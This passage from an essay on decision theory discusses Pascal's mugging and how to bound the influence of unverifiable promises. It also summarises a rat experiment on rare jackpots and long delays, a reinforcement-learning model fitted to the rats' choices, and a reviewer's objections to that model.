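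Another clue is who determines the size of the payoff. A train's mass and speed determine how much damage it does, whatever the driver thinks about the risk. A mugger can add zeros to a promise at no cost, and has a reason to do so whenever the victim hesitates. One commenter on Sotala's post suggests assuming that the probability of anyone being able to change an agent's utility by an amount U falls at least as fast as 1/U. For some constant c, an offer's contribution to expected utility is then at most

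U × c/U = c

If c is less than the value of the wallet, no promise or threat is large enough to make the agent hand it over. The agent shouldn't apply this limit to the railway crossing, where the probability comes from accident records and not from a stranger's claim.

However, a stranger's warning can also be genuine. Someone who shouts that the bridge ahead has collapsed is describing an unlikely disaster, but a driver who ignored all such warnings would eventually drive off a bridge. The sensible response is to slow down and look, which takes little time and settles the question. Pascal has no similar way to check what Bostrom's mugger says before handing over the wallet.

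### Rats that avoid rare disasters

An agent could also treat rare losses differently from rare gains, and an experiment with rats suggests that some animals do. *Specific Sensitivity to Rare and Extreme Events* describes 20 rats that chose repeatedly between four holes in a wall. A choice could bring sugar pellets or a delay without food. With a probability below 1%, some holes gave a jackpot of 80 pellets and some caused a delay of 240 seconds. One hole could produce both extremes, one neither, and the other two one each.

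The holes that never led to the longest delay made rats wait longer in ordinary trials, and the holes with a jackpot usually gave fewer pellets. A rat that considered only common outcomes would therefore have missed the jackpot and risked the longest delay.

Over 41 sessions of about 120 choices each, 13 of the 20 rats almost completely avoided the holes with the long delay, but only sometimes chose those with a jackpot. Five others showed no preference for avoiding extreme losses over seeking extreme gains, and the other two fit neither pattern. The researchers point out that a rat can be sure to avoid the long delay by never choosing those holes, but it cannot guarantee a jackpot.

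They then fitted reinforcement-learning models to each rat's choices. Ordinary Q-learning, which averages all the outcomes, fitted poorly for almost every rat. Their extended model gave each hole the value

V = λ₁G + λ₂L + γ₁J + γ₂B

G and L are running averages of the hole's gains and losses. J is 1 if the hole can produce a jackpot and 0 otherwise, and B is defined the same way for the long delay. The λs and γs are weights that vary from rat to rat. For 17 of the 20 rats, the best-fitting version included at least one of the γ terms, and the rats that avoided the long delay tended to have a negative γ₂.

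Thousands of safe trips could not dilute a fixed term of this kind, so it would solve a problem that averaging causes for artificial agents. A designer could apply a similar penalty to every action known to risk a catastrophe. Like other objectives that weight losses more heavily than gains, it would protect against promises but not against threats.

One of the paper's reviewers doubted that the model shows any specific sensitivity to extreme events. The reviewer thought γ₂ only makes two of the four holes more or less attractive, whether or not the rat has experienced the long delay there. Those holes also had more variable losses in general, and their less extreme delays could have put the rats off. The researchers replied that their model assumes a rat learns about an extreme outcome the first time it happens.

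The reviewer also criticised the layout. The researchers had put the two options without the long delay at the holes each rat had preferred in earlier training, and many rats made about 90% of their choices at those holes. Some of the apparent caution may therefore have been a preference for familiar holes. The researchers replied that most rats tried several holes, which they took as evidence against a simple preference for one location.

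Four of the rats experienced the long delay only once. If they avoided that hole afterwards, the hot stove effect could explain it without the rats giving disasters any special weight. In any case, all the rats had experienced the long delay at least once, unlike an agent that has completed 100,000 safe runs. The reviewer observes that people, like that agent, have often never experienced the real disasters they hear about, and that they tend to ignore what they have heard when making decisions.
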